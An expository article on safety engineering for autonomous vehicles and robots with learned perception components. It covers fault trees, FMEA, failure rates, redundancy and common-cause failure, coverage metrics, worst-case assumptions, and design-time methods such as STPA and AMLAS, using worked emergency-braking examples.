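# Runtime safety reasoning and supervision for autonomous systems with learned components

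## How engineers analyse failures, and what a learned component is

Runtime safety reasoning and supervision is a branch of safety engineering. It covers the checks that run inside a car, aircraft or robot while it operates, and the actions that limit or replace the machine's behaviour when a check fails. The subject has grown because autonomous machines, which operate without human control, now rely on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification.

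Most safety work happens before anyone builds the system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace the discipline to around 1950, when space flight and new weapons brought risks that trial and error could not manage. Engineers still use its methods daily, and most of the vocabulary of runtime supervision comes from them.

### The basic terms

A *fault* is a defect, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. An *error* is the incorrect internal state that a fault produces, such as a wrong number in a controller's memory. A *failure* occurs when an outside observer would judge that a component has stopped doing its job. A fault can lie dormant for years before it causes an error, as with a bug in code that runs only on 29 February. The failure of a small part is a fault in the larger unit that contains it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace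 Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) uses the words differently, reserving "failure" for the basic events that start a chain and calling everything that follows from them a "fault".

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car without working brakes is in a hazardous state whether or not anyone is in front of it. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both depend heavily on where the machine works. McDermid, Jia and Habli compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it moves among frail people who may act unpredictably, so designers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

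For that reason engineers fix an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend the system to operate. For a car these include the types of road, the speed limits and the weather. They also look for a *safe state*, in which the system can remain at acceptable risk. For a car this usually means standing still, out of the way of traffic. Safety standards assign each safety function an *integrity level*, a grade that sets how rigorously developers must build and verify it. Developers must produce more evidence when a malfunction would have worse consequences. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has four grades, A to D, and braking normally falls under D, the strictest.

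### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst takes each part of a system in turn, lists the ways it can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. The US military issued a procedure for this in 1949, and the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two standards with a common one.

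Take an electronic brake with no mechanical link between pedal and wheels. Two sensors measure the position of the pedal. One control unit reads both sensors, acts on the higher reading and sends commands to an electric motor at each wheel. Three rows of its FMEA might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Detection | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of the two pedal sensors | Output stuck at "not pressed" | None at first; the other sensor still works | Control unit compares the two readings | Warn the driver; replace the sensor |
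| Control unit | Processor halts | No wheel brakes | Watchdog timer, a separate circuit that expects a regular signal from the processor | None in this design; add a second control unit |
| Motor at one wheel | Seizes in the released position | Three wheels brake; the car takes longer to stop and pulls to one side | Motor position does not match the command | Shift braking force to the other wheels |

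The control unit's row matters most to the designer because it shows a *single point of failure*, a part whose failure alone produces the hazard. Detecting that failure doesn't help much, because a watchdog timer that detects a dead processor cannot apply the brakes.

How a part fails can matter as much as how often it fails. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, analyse two amplifiers connected in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the system failed only when both amplifiers did, its failure probability would be 1 in a million. But a short circuit in either amplifier makes the whole system fail. In their table, 90% of failures are of the harmless "open" type, 5% are short circuits, and the remaining 5% cover 28 other modes, which they count as critical to be safe. Adding up the critical modes of both amplifiers gives a probability of 2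 in 10,000, which is 200 times higher than 1 in a million.

Engineers using FMEA mainly examine one failure at a time. Vesely and colleagues describe a version that tabulates pairs of failures, but they consider it feasible only for fairly simple systems.

### A fault tree for the same brake

Fault-tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting from one unwanted event, the *top event*, and tracing its causes down to basic events for which failure data exist. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method around 1962 while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile, and Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns with it. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* applied it to the whole missile system, with inadvertent launch as one of the top events.

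For the brake, let the top event be that the driver presses the pedal and no wheel brakes:

```
No wheel brakes when the driver presses the pedal
  OR
  |-- Control unit fails                    0.00001
  |-- No signal from the pedal
        AND
        |-- Sensor A fails                  0.001
        |-- Sensor B fails                  0.001
```

Gates show how events combine to cause the event above them. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, gives a simple rule for choosing between them. If an event would cause the next higher event by itself, the designer uses an OR gate. Otherwise, the designer works out which events are necessary and sufficient together and uses an AND gate.

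The wheel motor in the FMEA does not appear in the fault tree because one seized motor does not cause this top event. Four seized motors would, but Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against developing an AND gate with four or more inputs if the inputs share no hardware and smaller combinations already lead to the same result.

The probabilities come from failure rates. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability that it fails within time *t* is

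P = 1 − e^(−λt),

which is very nearly λ*t* when that product is below 0.1. Suppose that each sensor fails at a rate of one in a million per hour and the control unit at one in a hundred million (round numbers, chosen for illustration), and that the car runs for 1,000 hours between inspections with no repairs. Each sensor then has a failure probability of 0.001 and the control unit one of 0.00001.

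The probabilities multiply at the AND gate, giving 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The rule at the OR gate is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), where the last term avoids double-counting the cases in which both events occur. That term is only one in a hundred billion here, so analysts leave it out and add the two probabilities. The top event has a probability of 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011, or 11 in a million.

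Ten of those eleven come from the control unit. A third pedal sensor would therefore barely change the total, but a second control unit, joined to the first by an AND gate, would cut it to about 1 in a million. This ranking of causes is often more useful than the total. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that typically only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the top event.

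Early in the Apollo programme, according to the same handbook, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and it was unacceptably low. NASA responded by giving up such calculations and relying on FMEA and other qualitative methods. It changed its mind after the Challenger accident of 1986.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation holds only if the analyst knows how the parts can fail. A fault tree covers the faults that its author judged realistic, and its probability doesn't account for any others. Vesely and colleagues write that a system with a calculated failure probability like 10^−16 will fail at a much higher rate, in some way that nobody considered. Two decades later, Stamatelatos and colleagues called results of 10^−9 or lower "fictitious".

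The analyst must also know the failure rates. The best source is a record of the same part in the same kind of use, followed by records of similar parts, laboratory tests and, finally, general handbooks. The exponential formula also assumes a constant failure rate, so it applies only to parts that are past their early defects and not yet wearing out.

Multiplying probabilities at the AND gate is correct only if the sensors fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues show the effect of this assumption with three redundant components, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, the probability of losing all three is one in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that all three share, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the probability is 1 in 100,000, which is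 ten thousand times higher. In the brake, the same 1% applied to the two pedal sensors would add 10 in a million to the probability of the top event. That is ten times the total for the improved design with two control units, so it would cancel most of the improvement from adding the second unit.

A less visible assumption is the baseline, which Boeing's 1963 plan took to be the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". The tree describes departures from that baseline, and each event in it either happens or does not.

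All this is reasonable for a brake. Engineers have decades of records on how sensors and processors fail. They can test parts from different production batches to look for shared flaws. Above all, a specification defines what the control unit must output for every pedal position, so anyone can check whether an output is right.

### What a learned component is

Nobody can write that kind of specification for recognising a person in a photograph. A pedestrian may be a child in a yellow raincoat, a man bent over a pushchair or a pair of legs below an open car door, and no list of rules about pixel brightness covers them all. Developers instead build the component by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, on images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training procedure compares the network's output with the marks and changes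 the values slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this until the network also does well on images outside the training set. The finished function is ordinary arithmetic and runs on an ordinary chip, but no document specifies the correct output for every possible image.

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a driverless car the same chain usually goes by the names sensing, perception, planning and control:

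- *Sensing* produces raw measurements, such as camera images and laser distances.
- *Perception* turns the measurements into a model of the surroundings: where the lanes run, what each object is, how fast it moves.
- *Planning* chooses a course of action on the basis of that model.
- *Control* converts the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

Conventional software can do some of this. An aircraft calculates its altitude from air pressure using a known formula, with corrections for the weather. London's Docklands Light Railway has run trains autonomously for decades with a good safety record, helped by barriers that keep people off the tracks and signals that control the traffic. Engineers use learned components where the surroundings are open and the task is hard to define, most often in perception and increasingly in planning. Some developers train a single network to cover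 several links of the chain.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses automatic emergency braking to show why a car cannot easily do without learned perception. A laser scanner reliably measures the distance to an obstacle. That may be enough for a mobile robot in a factory, which can compare this distance with its braking distance and stop in time. On a road, a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and the laser signal does not contain enough information to tell them apart. A car that stopped for every object would be close to useless. The camera image contains the information needed, but only a trained network can extract it.

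A driverless car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves roughly 16 metres, or a little under 1.2 seconds, before the brakes must engage. In that time, the camera records the scene. The perception network marks a region of the image as "pedestrian", with a position and a confidence score. Planning selects an emergency stop, control sends the command, and the brake motors apply the brakes.

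If the network does not report the pedestrian, the planner's model shows a clear road. The planner holds the speed, control follows the plan, and the working brake receives no command. The hazard is that the car drives towards a person and has no plan to stop. Engineers call the missed pedestrian a *false negative*. The opposite mistake, a *false positive*, can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

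One response is to add something that watches the learned component while the car drives. A *monitor* observes the system during operation and raises an alarm when the system violates a set condition. A *supervisor* is a monitor that also has the authority to limit or replace the learned component's commands. A *fallback* is the behaviour that takes over when the supervisor rejects a command, for example braking to a halt in the lane. (The literature is looser than this: Ferreira and colleagues use "safety monitor" for detection and reaction together.)

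The idea of using a monitor to catch a part's failures is older than learned components. *Fault Tree for Safety* includes a part with a safety monitor that detects its failure and blocks the consequences. The unwanted event occurs only if both the part and the monitor fail, which a fault tree represents with an AND gate. If the part fails once in 1,000 trips and the monitor misses one failure in 100, a failure gets through once in 100,000 trips, provided that whatever causes the part to fail does not also cause the monitor to fail.

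## Why failure analysis and worst-case assumptions fall short for learned components

A network that recognises pedestrians provides much less of the information that FMEA and fault trees need than the electronic brake did. The argument that these methods fall short has five premises. Some are stronger than others, and several also apply to ordinary software.

Engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees for hardware. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware failures are largely random, so engineers can measure how often a part fails. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and only a change to the design removes them. Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI-based systems. The problem already exists in conventional software, and learned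 components add to it.

### No finite list of failure modes

The pedestrian detector's failure modes are few and easy to list in an FMEA because they describe only its outputs. The detector can miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, put one in the wrong place or report one too late. The causes are harder to list. A pedal sensor sticks because of a broken wire or a worn contact, but the network misses a pedestrian because of what is in the image, perhaps a man bent over a pushchair at dusk or a child whose raincoat matches the van behind. An analyst can keep adding causes and has no way of knowing when to stop.

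Testing a few typical cases doesn't show how a neural network will behave in others. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that networks are highly nonlinear, so a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. A network that detects one pedestrian may miss another who looks almost the same. The analyst also can't start from the requirements and ask how the network might violate each one, because a learned component has no sound and complete requirements specification, as Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) observe in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*.

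Some of these problems also affect systems with hand-written software. For example, Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe mobile robots in an open work yard whose evasive manoeuvres may be inadequate for a kind of moving object that the engineers did not think of. Nolte and colleagues call such surroundings an *open context* and argue that it causes much of the difficulty that people attribute to AI. The problem specific to the network is that its parameters don't divide into parts that an analyst could examine one at a time.

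On an open road, nobody can list every scene in advance, even in principle. This limit matters less in a fenced warehouse. Analysts can still list broad kinds of failure and their causes, as in the "AI-FMEA" of *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026).

### An error rate that depends on the scene

In the fault tree for the brake, each pedal sensor had a failure probability of 0.001. It is less clear whether an analyst could assign a probability to the network missing the pedestrian.

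Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out what the number would mean. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic: it gives the same output for the same image every time, right or wrong. Chance enters only through the images it receives. Let 1(x) be 1 if the network is wrong on input x and 0 if it is right, and let P(x) be the probability that x occurs. Then

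P(failure) = Σ 1(x) P(x), summed over all inputs x.

A learned component's failure rate depends on both the network and its surroundings. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night (invented numbers), and 90% of encounters happen by day. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or about 6 in 1,000. A taxi with the same software that works only at night would miss 50 in 1,000.

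Real detectors vary in this way. *MobileOcc* (2025), a paper on a dataset for mobile robots, reports that the detector missed more people at night in a manual check of 300 frames. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on pedestrians and found that hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or head. Parked cars can hide the lower body of someone stepping out from between them.

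Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, report error rates for networks that find cars in laser-scanner data. On KITTI, a public driving dataset, 34% of detections closer than about 35 metres were wrong, compared with 76% of those farther away. On nuScenes, another dataset, 33% were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain, though the rain scenes also differed in location and traffic. The wrong detections include boxes that overlapped a real car too little.

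They also calculated how much data it takes to show that a detector meets a target in one condition. At their chosen error probability, showing that fewer than 1% of the detections the system accepts are wrong takes roughly 370 independent recordings with no accepted errors. Their nuScenes test sets contained between 9 and 12 recordings of rain.

Pai puts a network into a fault tree anyway, for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The network's share of the risk budget is 2 missed signs in 10,000. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6, so it fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If the chance of a miss is 10% in each image and the misses are independent, the chance of that failure is about 5 in 100,000, well within the budget.

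But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light. If the system either detected the sign in all of them or missed it in all of them, it would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the budget. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic image sequences. Pai also warns that the miss rate may change over time if the inputs change.

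So a failure probability does have meaning for a network if the analyst states the mix of situations. The rate will always depend on that mix. Analysts do not yet know the mix, but more recordings would help. Even a correct average is of limited use to a car passing parked vehicles at dusk, because the rate in that scene may be many times higher.

Ordinary software also fails on some inputs and not on others, and engineers mostly decline to assign it a failure probability. According to Pai, aviation guidelines deliberately avoid such probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process instead. Adler and Klaes describe the same policy in industrial safety standards, where numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. They add that neural networks would miss the strictest targets by a wide margin. The highest integrity level in those standards allows at most one failure in 10,000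 demands, while in 2022 networks for common classification tasks typically got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs wrong. The comparison is rough, since a car captures many images of a pedestrian, and better networks would narrow the gap.

### Harm with nothing broken

In the earlier example, the system could miss the pedestrian even if the camera, the processor and the brakes all worked. The network would compute exactly the function that training produced, but that function does not detect a person half hidden by a parked van. An investigator would find no broken part after the crash.

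This is a *functional insufficiency*, a limit of the intended function that causes a hazard even though nothing has broken. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers functional insufficiencies. In ISO 21448, a *triggering condition* is the circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour, such as heavy rain.

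Problems with a single sensor can fall under ISO 26262, ISO 21448, or both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector that has lost sensitivity under ISO 26262, and droplets in the air that scatter the laser beam under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both.

A component with a low rating under ISO 26262 can still be harmful. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that falls below the lowest integrity level and so needs only ordinary quality management. The module can still cause a hazard by failing to identify objects under specific conditions.

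In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, uses the crash to explain why malfunctions are no longer the only concern.

The fault trees in Boeing's 1963 plan described departures from the system "as designed". A functional insufficiency is part of the design, so it never appears as a departure. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, similarly criticize conventional methods for assuming that hazards come from failed components, when they can also come from interactions between working ones. Suppose the perception software waits for one second of consistent detections before it reports a pedestrian, to avoid braking for shadows, and the planner then spends half a second checking that an emergency stop is safe. Both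 work as designed, but together they take 1.5 seconds when the car has just under 1.2 seconds available.

I think this premise reflects how analysts usually apply the methods more than a limit of the methods themselves. An analyst can draw a box labelled "network does not report the pedestrian". Pai's fault tree contains such a box, for insufficient performance, though Pai acknowledges that this departs from standard practice. It is harder to find out which scenes belong in the box, which leads back to the endless list. Conventional systems have functional insufficiencies too. A radar can pick up false reflections without any learned component, and the early version of ISO 21448 already covered driver-assistance systems that leave the human in charge.

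### Redundant networks that fail together

Engineers deal with an unreliable pedal sensor by adding a second one. Suppose they also use two networks for pedestrian detection, each with the miss rate of 0.0059 from the day-and-night example. An AND gate multiplies the two rates to give 0.000035, or 35 in a million.

The AND gate's result is too low even if the networks fail independently by day and independently at night. Both miss the same pedestrian in one in a million encounters by day and in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of encounters at night. Weighting these rates by the share of encounters in each condition gives a joint rate of 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or about 250 in a million, seven times the AND gate's result. Multiplying the average miss rates doesn't account for darkness raising both at once.

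The networks probably won't fail independently at night either. If their training images contain few people stepping out from behind parked cars, both networks will tend to miss such people.

Patel and Jung's results are consistent with this, although they did not set out to measure it. Each of their detectors consisted of four networks with the same design and training data, which differed only in the random numbers used in training. They kept a detection only if at least three networks placed overlapping boxes there. All the wrong detections counted above had passed that vote, including the 76% at long range on KITTI. If the networks' errors were independent, three of them would rarely put a wrong box in the same place. However, some of the boxes may have surrounded real cars that the annotators had not marked, and false detections of cars are only indirect evidence about missed pedestrians.

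Redundant hardware is known to fail from shared causes. The share of such failures may be much larger with neural networks, and engineers lack the decades of records needed to estimate it. They can reduce it by using different sensors and training data, so the limit is partly practical, but they can't expect to eliminate it while both networks receive input from the same dark street. Ordinary software has the problem in an extreme form, since two copies of a program contain the same bugs and fail on the same input.

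### Code coverage and traceability

Since aviation engineers don't assign failure probabilities to software, they need other evidence that it is safe. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, they have to show that a program implements its requirements "and nothing else" (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and derive tests from the requirements. Then they measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the program contains an unintended function.

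Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict form of test coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the pedal is pressed and the car is moving", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) show that the result of MC/DC depends on that function. If it is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, the code has no branches, and a single test achieves full coverage even if the network misses every pedestrian. If it is ReLU, which returns the sum when positive and zero otherwise, every neuron contains a branch. The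 number of possible combinations of branch outcomes doubles with each neuron, reaching about 10^30 for 100 neurons. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider the criterion either trivial to satisfy or close to intractable.

Other researchers have proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates several of these metrics and considers them likely candidates for certification because they resemble the established ones. I find the objection in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) more convincing. In ordinary code, a programmer defines a condition such as "the car is moving", so testing it as both true and false covers two real situations. Nobody can fix a neuron's meaning in advance, so a set of tests could switch every neuron on and off without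 including a single half-hidden pedestrian.

Tracing fails for a similar reason. A developer can point to the line of code that compares the two pedal sensors, but not to the weights that deal with pushchairs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes this partly to non-deterministic behaviour, which would make tests unrepeatable. Pai's account of a fixed network contradicts that, and I think Pai is right. Engineers can repeat a test, but they can't infer from one image how the network will treat the next.

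Developers must therefore rely mostly on testing. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* shows that testing can't provide enough evidence for aircraft on its own. All the aircraft of one type fly about a billion hours in their lifetime, and regulators want no catastrophic failure in that time. Developers can test for perhaps 100,000 hours. If nothing fails during testing, the chance of another 100,000 hours without failure is about 50%, and the chance of a billion is negligible. This limit applies to any software, but a learned component comes only with its training data, without the requirements and visible design that give engineers independent grounds for confidence in conventional software.

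Mathematical proof can fill part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues studied small networks that suggest motions for a car on a motorway, based on 84 numbers such as the car's speed and details of nearby vehicles. For the largest network, a computer proved in about three hours that it would never suggest moving left faster than 3 metres per second when another vehicle was on the left. The proof was possible because "a vehicle is on the left" is a simple condition on the inputs. Nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian is in the picture" as a condition on pixels, so there is no comparable statement to prove about the pedestrian detector, even with faster proof tools. Of the five premises, this one is the most specific to learned components.

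### The price of assuming the worst

When engineers can't predict a condition, they often make a *worst-case assumption*, which means they choose a pessimistic value at design time and apply it in every situation. This is attractive because a car that is safe at that value is also safe at every better one, so it doesn't have to determine which value currently applies.

Suppose a car can see 30 metres ahead and needs 0.5 seconds to react. At speed v and braking deceleration a, its stopping distance is

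d = v²/(2a) + 0.5v.

The highest safe speed is the one at which d equals 30 metres. If the designers assume a slippery road with a deceleration of 3 m/s², that speed is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The car covers 6 metres while reacting and 24 while braking. With a known available deceleration of 7 m/s², the limit rises to about 17.3 m/s, or 62 km/h. The fixed assumption therefore lowers the car's highest safe speed by almost a third on every dry day.

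Combining pessimistic assumptions lowers the speed limit further. If the designers also assume that someone may step out 10 metres ahead on any street, the limit falls to 6.4 m/s (23 km/h), even on streets with no parked cars.

Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes have argued for years that worst-case assumptions are too restrictive for autonomous systems. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue that these systems face too many uncertainties for engineers to predict their behaviour in every situation. With established methods, engineers would have to make very strict worst-case assumptions, which would make development at a reasonable cost impossible. *Dynamic Risk Management for Safely Automating Connected Driving Maneuvers* (2021) also attributes overly restrictive requirements and less useful vehicles to static assumptions.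 Adler and Klaes give a factory example in which a permanent limit on the speed and force of a robot's gripper lowers its performance even when no human is nearby. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles fast and safe*, pilot studies by German carmakers found that passengers experience autonomous vehicles as mostly slow and hesitant.

These researchers are promoting an alternative, assessing risk while the system operates, and they assert the drawbacks of worst-case assumptions more than they measure them. The braking example supports them, but it also shows how the cautious value can prevent a collision. Suppose the car's software wrongly concludes that 7 m/s² of braking is available when the road allows only 3. At 17.3 m/s, the car now needs about 58 metres to stop. It reaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead at 13 m/s, or 47 km/h, whereas a car limited to 12 m/s would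 have stopped just in time. Dropping the worst-case assumption is only worthwhile if the car's estimate of available braking is dependable, and that estimate may come from another learned component.

Worst-case reasoning is also impractical when the unknown is the learned component's behaviour. Engineers can justify a lower bound on braking from the physics of tyres and road surfaces, but in the worst case a pedestrian detector misses every pedestrian, so a vehicle designed for that case could not safely move.

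Designers have to assume some limit on the error to get a machine that moves. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues did this for an underwater pipeline-inspection vehicle in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The perception network was too complex to include in their mathematical model, so they assumed that its distance and heading readings always stay within a fixed error bound. They expect real conditions to violate such assumptions. For example, more particles in the water than expected can degrade the sonar images, and the vehicle may then hit an obstacle despite the proof that it would not.

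## The case for extending analysis at design time

Many safety engineers accept that learned components are hard to analyze with FMEA and fault trees, but want to extend these methods rather than abandon them. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes". A driverless car still has hazards, and its designers still have to look for single points of failure. The group sees a gap between safety engineers and the people who train networks, and intends its approach to connect their work.

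The approach produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A process called SACE covers the whole machine in eight phases. For the car in the city street, they look like this:

1. Define the operating context, such as streets with parked cars and a limit of 50 km/h.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios one by one, because the surroundings are too complex to analyse all at once.
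3. Write a safe operating concept, which describes how the car stays safe in normal driving, in a sudden rainstorm and after a failure.
4. Derive safety requirements for the whole car from that concept.
5. Break the design down into parts and give each part its share of the requirements.
6. Work upwards from failures of the parts, using conventional FMEA but also covering a network's false negatives and misclassifications.
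7. Plan for operation outside the intended context, where handing control back to a person may be impracticable or unethical.
8. Verify the car through scenario-based tests and simulation.

A companion process, AMLAS, covers each learned component. Developers define the network's role in the car and derive performance and robustness requirements for it. They check that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. After training, they test the network on data not used in development, then confirm that the results hold on the car's hardware.

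Engineers derive the network's requirements from the car's by analysing perception and decision-making separately. For perception, they look for errors in the car's model of its surroundings that could lead to a dangerous decision. Molloy (2022) adapts established methods such as the hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply a fixed set of prompts, called guidewords, to each function. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives one such set: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the function "report pedestrians", "omission" means missing a pedestrian and "value" could mean reporting one in the wrong place. Molloy adds the environment's effects on sensors and the ways learned components fail. For decision-making, engineers look for choices that would be wrong even if the car's model of its surroundings were perfect.

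Engineers have completed the AMLAS process for real components. Developers outside York used it for an emergency brake that protects pedestrians, and the York group worked with a satellite company on a network that detects wildfires. But McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. A team could complete every phase and still not know whether missing 6 pedestrians in 1,000 is acceptable.

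### From a hazard to a condition that a monitor can check

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem: accidents happen when controllers fail to keep a system within its safety constraints, even if nothing has broken. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis et al., 2022) applies the method to automatic emergency braking, and the pedestrian example can follow that analysis closely.

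Analysts begin with *losses*, the outcomes they want to prevent. Gautham and colleagues list injury or death in a collision, damage to property, and loss of reputation. The analysts then identify the hazards that can lead to these losses, such as an unsafe distance to a pedestrian, and derive a constraint from each hazard. In this example, the car must always keep a safe distance.

Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback between them. In the driverless car, the planner controls the car's motion through the brakes, and the camera and perception network provide feedback. Diemert and Weber explain that a controller may contain a *process model*, an internal representation of the process it controls, and that this model can be wrong. When the network misses the pedestrian, the planner's process model shows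 a clear road.

The analysts then go through the commands and consider when each would be dangerous. They check what happens if a controller gives the command, doesn't give it, gives it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. The dangerous cases are *unsafe control actions*. For the braking command they could include these:

- The planner does not command braking when the car is about to hit a pedestrian.
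- The planner commands braking too late for the car to stop.
- The planner releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian.
- The planner commands hard braking for a shadow while another car follows closely.

Finally, the analysts write *causal scenarios* that explain how each unsafe control action could happen. For example, the planner might fail to command braking because the network missed the pedestrian, or because the planner was using old data after a delay on the car's data bus, the shared line over which its computers exchange messages.

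The missing braking command leads to a condition that a monitor can check. Gautham and colleagues use this one: when the time to collision is shorter than the stopping time, the car's speed must be falling. For a distance d, speed v and braking deceleration a, the time to collision is d/v and the stopping time is v/a. The condition therefore applies when

d < v²/a.

This is twice the braking distance, which is v²/(2a). At 14 metres per second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it comes to 28 metres. The pedestrian steps out at 30 metres, so the condition applies about 0.14 seconds later. If the speed is not falling by then, the monitor raises an alarm. The car needs 14 of the remaining 28 metres to stop, which leaves one second to engage the brakes.

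A planner that works correctly but takes half a second to react would also set off this alarm. The designers could allow an extra half-second before the alarm, but that would leave only half a second to engage the brakes. They also need a reliable value for d. If the monitor takes d from the network that missed the pedestrian, it has no object to measure the distance to, and the condition never applies. The causal scenarios show this dependence at design time, so the designers can give the monitor a separate source of distance, such as radar.

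Gautham and colleagues tested several monitors by injecting faults into a simulated car. In one run, the emergency brake engaged but sent the wrong status to the speed controller, which kept accelerating. The gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that, while monitors at the speed controller and on the data bus did not detect it. In another run, extra messages on the bus delayed the sensor data. The bus monitor raised an alarm much earlier than the monitor that compared the time to collision with the stopping time.

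The results support placing monitors close to the possible causes of a hazard. But both faults came from scenarios the monitors were designed for, and neither was a missed pedestrian.

### FMEA for the training process

Engineers can also analyse how developers make the network. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts *process FMEA*, a method carmakers use to find weak steps in manufacturing. It divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed network. A team can list all of these steps, which it can't do for the images that a network will get wrong.

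Some rows for the pedestrian detector might look like this. The failures and controls come from Schmitt and colleagues, while the effects are illustrations:

| Step | What goes wrong | Possible effect | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect data | Collection takes too long and the images go out of date | All the pedestrians wear summer clothes, and the network misses people in winter coats | Specify the places, seasons, times of day and weather to cover |
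| Prepare labels | Marks in the images are wrong or missing | The network treats half-hidden people as background | Use a standard procedure to clean the labels |
| Train | The network fits the training images too closely | It misses people who look slightly different | Cross-validation, which means testing on different parts of the data in turn |
| Validate | The test images are not independent of the training images | The measured miss rate is too low | Collect an independent test set |
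| Deploy | The network continues to learn on the road | Its behaviour departs from the version that engineers tested | Do not allow learning during operation |
| Analyse feedback | Nobody collects the network's errors | The miss rate rises unnoticed as streets change | Monitor the inputs for change and track safety indicators |

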